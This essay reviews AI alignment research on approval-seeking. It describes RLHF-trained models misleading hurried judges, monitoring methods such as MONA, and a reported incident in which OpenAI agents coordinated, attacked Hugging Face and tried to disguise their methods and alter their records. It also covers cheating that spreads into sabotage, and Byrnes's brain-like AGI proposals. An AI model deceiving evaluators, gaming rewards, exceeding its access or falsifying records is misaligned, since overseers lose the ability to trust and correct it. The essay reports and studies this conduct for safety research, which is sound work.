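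A language model starts by learning to predict text. It has no innate liking for approval of the kind Smith attributed to people, and nothing like the Approval Reward that Byrnes hypothesizes. Even a model that has learned to get good ratings doesn't necessarily want them. The experiments can therefore show what conduct ratings encourage, but not whether a creature that naturally enjoyed approval would come to want to deserve it.

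### More approval for the same work

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes models better or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, on which they could run their own tests. The table shows how much their approval rose and how often they accepted wrong outputs.

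| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after the training, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people thought of. Like the joiner's panel, these changes improved what the judge could see.

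The models were small by today's standards and the judges were in a hurry, so the figures may not apply to larger models or more patient judges. But the programming reward came from the two easiest tests, not from human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because they had noticed that people rely on easy tests, and the resulting programs still misled people.

They also tried rewarding the models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the models gave more right answers but argued for them badly, so judges often said they were unsure. The change worked, but people had trouble recognising the merit it produced. It was also possible only because someone already knew the answers, and trainers need ratings most when nobody knows them.

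It is harder to tell whether the models that misled people contained any record that their answers were wrong. Such a record would make them more like a joiner who knowingly hides a bad fixing than one who has persuaded himself it is sound. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models that misled people.

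*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats this kind of failure as a sign that the probe doesn't transfer between tasks, which doesn't prove there was nothing to find. The paper is about a similar gap, between answers that look sourced and answers that are. People can tell the two apart only by checking the sources, and those who rate answers for training seldom do, because checking takes a lot of work.

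### Rewarding each step in advance

A model that works in several steps can also use the early ones to arrange a good rating later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and the model gains nothing at that step from later rewards. This method is close to the present rating, and they cite Christiano's approval-directed agents, which have a similar aim.

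In the first MONA experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The overseer, another language model, graded the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, and favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 0.9 either way, so training favours neither kind.

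In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests. Models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but their programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the models would have an incentive to write thorough ones only if the overseer noticed thoroughness and rewarded it.

In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and based its decision on the tone. After training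 with MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decisions.

MONA would not have helped with the problem Wen and colleagues found, because their models misled people in a single answer, and a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its current step look good. MONA also requires the overseer to rely on forecasts and ignore results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model went back to slanting its summaries, this time to influence the copy.

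Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 2025. They showed judges a simulation of an answer's consequences so that flattery would be less effective. A customer who saw a simulation of the cabinet falling would be harder to please with a handsome panel. But this method again gives the machine a reason to control what the judge finds out. The two proposals address different kinds of cheating, and a machine capable of both would need some protection against each.

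MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good plans that look bad beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found the move that baffled experts in the program AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In a simple simulated world, an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and collecting its reward twice. Agents with an unreliable overseer had to plan further ahead to do the job at all, but planning too far ahead brought back the cheating. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

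### Telling a model who is judging

Trainers could describe their poor judge to the model instead of finding a better one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) labelled each training example with how easily the judge could be swayed. They then tested the model with a label for a strict judge that was never used in training.

In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition and the model said whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the judge's suggestibility. Models trained without labels accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers. Models trained with labels accepted 21.6 per cent when told that the judge was strict. Randomly shuffled labels brought no improvement, so the extra text alone didn't explain the difference.

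The method worked in six of the nine training runs behind that average and failed in three. The models also had some practice at honesty, since rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward whenever s was below 1. Dishonest judges were therefore not their only evidence of what an honest judge would want.

The labelled models also went back to accepting more wrong answers when the label described a more lenient judge. They had learned to suit their answers to the judge, much as Cooley's man boasts of a sharp deal to one acquaintance and hides it from another. This is useful if engineers can always specify a strict judge, but it is closer to seeking praise from a better audience than to caring whether the sum is right.

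In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents behaved much worse when they expected a strict judge. OpenAI was testing whether they could break into software, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

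METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce answers the scorer would accept. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, so they looked for ways to disguise their methods and alter their own records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check.

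The incident suggests that examining an agent's methods may lead it to fake those too, unless the examiner has evidence the agent can't alter. The incident doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse a huge number of records. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Agents given impossible tasks also had no legitimate way to succeed, though they could still have reported that they were stuck. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a simple desire for a high score of their own doesn't explain.

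### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it can lead to other misconduct. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. But if the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models cheated without becoming worse in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and repeats part of it.

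Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including willingness to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulations. In five training runs, models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those given permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested.

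Self-image may explain the benefit. A model that cheats against its trainers' wishes might come to see itself as the sort of agent that does bad things, whereas it would learn nothing about its character from cheating they had permitted. Bénabou and Tirole's joiner reasons similarly when payment makes him unsure that he is acting for the customer's sake.

There are at least two simpler explanations. In the text that models learn from, cheating probably appears alongside lying and sabotage, so training a model to cheat may also make it more likely to lie and sabotage. Permission would weaken that association, whether or not the model has an opinion of itself. Alternatively, the model may have learned to misbehave only when it sees the instruction used in training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports that even an arbitrary instruction,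 repeated throughout training, can keep a learned habit from appearing once the instruction is removed.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment counts against the simplest version of the self-image explanation. Before training models to cheat, they gave them about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to expose weaknesses in tests. The models came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it under challenge and approved of their own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. If a model's opinion of cheating were what mattered, the documents should have protected them.

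Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. In another experiment, they used documents to introduce an invented link, that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents made more such judgments after it learned to cheat. So the documents could create an association but not remove one.

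Learned associations therefore explain these results with the fewest assumptions. Riché and Warncke's explanation probably isn't sufficient alone. If the permissive instructions were only cues, they should have worked as well as before on the model that had read the documents, but one of them worked unreliably. A self-image could still matter if the documents changed only what the model says about cheating. Both experiments with documents used a single model and far less text than developers use, so neither settles the question.

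### Training for values instead of ratings

Parents who explain their rules seem to raise children who agree with those rules, and Anthropic is attempting something similar with Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules" and describes these values as "genuine care and ethical motivation". A spokesperson quoted by Nolan (2026) said models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

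The aim is what self-determination theory calls identification. But *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and rank responses. So ratings are still involved, though they now depend on a written standard. That should help where people's casual preferences are the problem, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning to satisfy whoever applies the standard.

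There is some evidence that training for good character spreads beyond the cases trainers use. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. The work comes from OpenAI, and a model that had become better at recognising what evaluators like would also be expected to score higher on benchmarks.

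Teaching values through documents alone has worked less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined training on documents about well-behaved AI. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models behaved better in situations resembling the documents, but the benefit often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. They also cite Mohammad Khursheed and colleagues, who added such documents to training on conversations that followed a constitution and found no further improvement. Jose and Stastny say that training on the scale developers use for a constitution may be more effective.

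Their own experiment suggests that a model's statements about its values do not reliably predict how it will develop. Researchers could test values training more directly by repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment on a model trained this way. They would ask it questions whose answers are known and reward it for the approval of hurried judges. If the model had learned to care about being right, its wrong answers should not become more convincing.

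## Building an inner judge into a brain-like AGI

Byrnes is trying to work out what would happen if a machine, unlike a language model, had an innate liking for approval. The machine would be what he calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet. It would learn much as he thinks the human brain does and keep learning throughout its life, and its programmers could write anything they liked into its reward function. Byrnes expects AGI to come from such systems and not from language models, though many AI researchers would disagree.

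*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) supposes that a team has already built a brain-like AGI, that it lies and cheats whenever this brings reward, and that the programmers ask what reward function to write instead. The paper looks for an answer in humans, because they also learn from rewards and some of them become honest and kind.

### How approval could turn into pride

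In a 2025 essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes explains his idea of Approval Reward. When a man is talking to his friend Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other, he feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she doesn't. Byrnes thinks this reaction is innate and then spreads to similar situations, including ones in which Zoe is absent and the man only imagines what she would think. The reaction is weaker when he only imagines her opinion, but he can have it whenever he likes, and Byrnes thinks most people have it thousands of times a day.

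Someone who often imagines how he looks to people he admires will come to enjoy thinking of himself as the sort of person they would like. Byrnes equates this enjoyment with pride and thinks it shapes a person's self-image. By his account, the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. Pride also helps people carry out long plans. Byrnes thinks that someone who seems to be giving up pleasure now to buy a car in three months is usually enjoying himself already, because he is proud of the plan and imagines telling his friends about it.

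This would help to explain the joiner who has made sound fixings behind panels for forty years without praise. In the example of the child who learned to share her toys, the reward r fell to zero once her mother stopped reacting. If imagining her mother's pleasure is itself rewarding, r might fall only to 0.2. After ten more occasions, V, the attraction of sharing, would then be about 0.36 instead of 0.23, and it would never drop below 0.2.

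*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, suggests why the imagined reward might not fade even though no real mother is there to back it up. He thinks the part of the brain that recognises thoughts about people learns only when a real person is present. At other times it keeps working without learning, so being alone doesn't teach anyone that other people's feelings have stopped mattering.

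Byrnes's example concerns compassion, which he attributes to the same brain circuit. An all-powerful being offers a man a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea. Nobody would find out, but he refuses because the thought of the aliens' deaths is unpleasant in itself. A machine rewarded only for its visible behaviour would have no such deterrent. Byrnes also describes a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it has followed a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want its owner to notice it following rules, which is different from being proud of following them.

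All this is a hypothesis, and even the groups of brain cells that Byrnes considers responsible are hypothetical. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports the first step, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. But it uses "norm" to mean only a regularity in behaviour, so its argument doesn't cover pride. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, in which people have a dedicated psychological system for learning social rules, following them and punishing anyone who breaks them. If that view is right, a machine with Approval Reward alone might lack much of what keeps people honest.

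### Alex and Hugh

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes describes a man, Alex, who is proud of his honesty. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who loves honesty, and a few words of praise from Hugh would mean a lot to him. Suppose Alex thinks of a trick that he is confident would convince Hugh that he is very honest. The real Hugh would be impressed. But Alex has to consider the plan before he can carry it out, and while he does, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This is unpleasant for Alex now, so the plan seems bad to him and he drops it.

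The imagined Hugh plays the role in Alex's mind that Demski and Christiano wanted a person's present judgment to play in a machine. Byrnes takes this as evidence that this arrangement can work in a generally intelligent mind. In an AGI, the human supervisor would take Hugh's place, and honesty would stand for a broader group of virtues such as loyalty and integrity.

Byrnes admits that Alex may still trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh Hugh's imagined reaction. Suppose Hugh's imagined disgust counts for −3 and the thought of winning his praise counts for +2. The total is −1, so Alex stays honest. If Hugh's praise would also get Alex a job, and the thought of the job adds 4, the total is +3 and Alex tricks Hugh.

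Hugh doesn't have to be alive, or even real. Byrnes mentions Jesus and cartoon characters as possible judges, and Cooley's painter consulted a dead friend. The judge doesn't have to be an expert either. A physicist can work on string theory in a way he thinks Jesus would approve of, though Jesus could not have checked the equations. Similarly, a kitchen machine's imagined customer might not understand the calculations for the resin anchors, and she couldn't tell it whether the anchors would hold, but she could still object to the machine lying about them.

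The example depends on how much the imagined Hugh knows. He is appalled because Alex imagines him knowing about the trick. If Alex pictured only what the real Hugh would witness, which is Alex seeming wonderfully honest, the imagined Hugh would be delighted. The idea that imagined approval is rewarding doesn't settle which of these scenes a person or a machine will imagine.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

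Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and is proud of what he knows. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. He enjoys hearing other people talk about it enthusiastically, and comes to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud of being a connoisseur, because the people he now admires would approve. Byrnes regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum, and most people's pride probably comes partly from each.

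The desire-first route resembles Smith's emulation, but Byrnes also partly explains where admiration comes from: we admire people who are enthusiastic about what we already enjoy.

The person-first route looks easier to build into a machine because the programmers could choose whom the machine admires, though they couldn't choose which of Hugh's reactions it learned from. Suppose Hugh approves of its conduct a hundred times in training, including ten times when it has fooled him. Its honesty would explain only 90 of those approvals, while seeming honest would explain all 100. Byrnes therefore expects the machine to learn to make a good impression, and to lie and cheat when that works better.

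The programmers might still succeed if the machine learned to be honest before it discovered the tricks, because they could stop its desires from changing in between. Byrnes doubts that it would happen in that order. People get annoyed only when they catch the machine misleading them, so their annoyance directly teaches it not to get caught. "Don't mislead people" isn't a simpler lesson either, since both lessons require the machine to track what the other person believes. If Byrnes is right, the machine would learn the wrong lesson from the first correction, and the programmers would have no good moment to stop its desires from changing. Parents run the same risk when they shout at a child for lying, because the child may only learn to lie better.

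This claim about the order of learning is a conjecture, but researchers could test it on much simpler machines. It also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the language models they studied became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, starting from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. That alone wouldn't make a machine honest, since any machine with a goal has reason to avoid confusion. But a machine that loved working things out might come to admire people who work things out and explain them clearly, and then be proud of doing the same. He thinks people develop pride in their compassion in a similar way. They find that compassionate friends are good to have, so they come to admire compassion and want to be compassionate themselves.

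Byrnes is less sure about another part of the mechanism, the urge to share what one enjoys. He used to think it came from wrongly assuming that other people have the same interests. A clever machine would soon correct that mistake and might then lose the urge. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other in some way that doesn't depend on a false belief, so the urge could last. He considers this an important open question.

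The link between loving the truth and telling it also seems weaker than Byrnes needs. An apprentice who loves well-made joints will probably make good ones even behind panels, but that love doesn't give him much reason to tell a customer about a bad one. Byrnes's main evidence is that he explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He also admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about people would propose such a roundabout method for making a machine honest. That could mean that the method is fragile, or that there is a simpler idea behind it that nobody has found yet.

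### A truth-seeking machine

Byrnes tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not alter them. It would try to work out how people could protect themselves against a dangerous superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. It would then discuss the options with people, who would decide what to do.

Byrnes thinks it has to be disagreeable because the more obvious motives fail. A machine that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even a machine that was proud of being helpful would tend to flatter, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who is mistaken. In the kitchen example, Byrnes's machine would keep telling the customer about the bad fixing after she asked it to stop.

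Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others he has thought of seem worse. Truth-loving people disagree with each other, so the machine might be wrong. People might also ignore it when it was right, though a good record in forecasting or mathematics would help. Being very persuasive would help too, but it would help a mistaken machine just as much. A machine that cared too much about the future would escape and deal with the problem itself, while one that cared too little wouldn't concentrate on what mattered. Byrnes thinks a level of concern between these extremes is possible because some people seem to have found it. He acknowledges that the machine would share part of his temperament, and that this familiarity probably influences his preference.

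A brain-like AGI would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers built one in, and Byrnes says in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that nobody yet knows how to do that. In later notes, he sketches what it would require. The machine needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can detect. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch many videos of people, which should lead it to form these concepts, and then having the programmers find and label them. The machine must also use the concepts when it thinks about people, so the programmers might add detectors for faces and voices, and a small reward for paying attention to someone.

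The machine would then need to talk to people. Someone would give it a problem and say "great!" when it found the answer. Videos could teach it to respond to other people's happiness, but not to their approval, because nobody in a video is reacting to the machine. Byrnes knows that wanting real people's approval leads to flattery. He would still keep some of that desire, because the machine is supposed to share its ideas with real people and because he thinks the desire also encourages respect for fairness.

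### When nobody can catch it

Byrnes discusses two objections in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. Suppose a man would gain 1 from a lie and lose 100 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, his expected loss is 5 and he tells the truth. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, his expected loss is 0.1 and he lies. A machine much cleverer than the people around it could make the chance smaller still.

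The optimist replies that fear of exposure doesn't fit the rest of Byrnes's behaviour. He worries about getting caught even by people who wouldn't much mind the lie, yet he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is confident he is right. He concludes that what he fears is failing to be honest and correct, in private as well as in public, and hiding a lie better doesn't reduce that fear. The optimist adds that someone who wants to look good to a cartoon character has no reason to brainwash the character, because it doesn't exist.

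The pessimist answers that people need real contact with others to stay decent, and tend to go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee had to deal with voters and foreign governments, so his case doesn't show what happens to someone with unchecked power. The optimist also suggests that engineers might find whatever makes this contact necessary in people and adjust it in a machine, though nobody has identified it yet.

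Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive great differences in power, but only if they form in the right way, and he hopes the desire-first route is one. He relies heavily on his own introspection, and people easily deceive themselves about why they behave well. A commenter on the notes suggests that even his confidence in public disagreements may include some expectation that others will eventually agree with him. The failure the pessimist fears is familiar in people, as when an official stays honest only until he can appoint his own auditors.

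### When the outcome matters more than the virtue

Byrnes would also give the machine Sympathy Reward, his name for the pleasure people take in a friend's happiness. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone would make a machine pursue human pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He wants Approval Reward partly to counter this, because it leads people to respect norms and other people's preferences. The pessimist worries that the machine's desire for an outcome will prevail in the end. The machine might never break a norm, but it could gradually change society's norms until they allowed what it wanted.

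The optimist replies that a machine proud of its virtues would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that Sympathy Reward overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should make it useful without letting it take over. Byrnes comes to think that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but that getting the balance wrong remains a real danger.

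A weakness in the argument for a middle setting is that the right setting may change as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose the machine counts each unit of human pleasure as 0.01 and breaking a norm as −10. Breaking the norm to produce 100 units scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the machine respects it. Once the machine can produce a million units, breaking the same norm scores 10,000 − 10 = 9,990, so the machine breaks it. Human societies can also lose a norm without anyone intending it, when people keep making convenient exceptions.

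### Correcting the judge or leaving it alone

A commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* asked what would correct an imagined judge who approved of the wrong things. Byrnes answered that he studies imagined judges to learn how such motives work and wasn't proposing to copy them into machines, just as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like one. His answer leaves the question open. Cooley's painter would have had the same problem if he had gradually come to imagine that his dead friend liked everything he painted.

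Byrnes's later plan partly addresses this, because the machine would keep talking to real people, and their reactions could correct its judge. But correcting it this way leads to what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose the programmers keep adjusting the machine's sense of good and bad to match people's verdicts. Eventually the machine will meet situations, perhaps created by new technology, in which the verdicts no longer reflect what the programmers meant. It may also find ways to influence the verdicts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a machine that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings. Even a machine that started out wanting to deserve approval could end up wanting only the ratings.

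If the programmers stop the adjustments instead, the machine can no longer learn to want the ratings, but it keeps learning about the world and its concepts change. Suppose its judge learned to condemn hidden fixings when joiners hid only bad ones. If manufacturers later put every good bracket inside the wall, the judge will condemn sound work. Byrnes's example is a machine that wants to help people and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by helping and conflict with the rest. A person would keep consulting his feelings until he reached an opinion, but a machine without human-like social instincts would have no such feelings. Its reaction, no longer adjusted, would resemble a fear of spiders, which can survive thousands of encounters with harmless ones because the fear makes each encounter frightening.

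Byrnes thinks it is more promising for the programmers to stop only certain kinds of adjustment in certain situations, as he thinks the brain does when no other person is present. He doesn't think they can solve the problem by choosing a good time to stop all the adjustments. But he has no general rule for deciding which kinds to stop.

His "value drift dilemma" is about how the machine's values might change over a longer period. If the programmers don't lock in a value such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what the machine will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they prevent moral progress, and the machine may break when circumstances change. People face both sides of this dilemma too. A radical teenager might ask his friends to shoot him if he ever becomes conservative, then grow into a conservative adult who believes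 he has merely become wiser.

Byrnes finds every option in these two dilemmas unacceptable, but he points out that humanity would face them even if AGI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep adjusting the judge and leave its values open, because human societies already do this. He hopes a truth-seeking machine would postpone some of the trouble by thinking about new technologies before anyone used them, although philosophical reflection alone can also change a thinker's concepts. He also expects the machine to use foresight to protect its values, which helps only if those values are already good when it starts protecting them. Under his choice, a machine that once wanted to deserve approval could still return to seeking approval alone.

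Another commenter suggests building a machine that predicts where a series of changes to its values would end. It could then refuse changes that would lead to torture without having to keep every value it started with. This proposal also depends on the machine starting with decent values, and the commenter would add some willingness to defer to people.

Byrnes says his ideas fall far short of a proper plan, which would list all its assumptions and include a way to test each one. He next intends to study why people's personalities differ, hoping to learn which innate drives make some people want the truth and others tell people what they want to hear.
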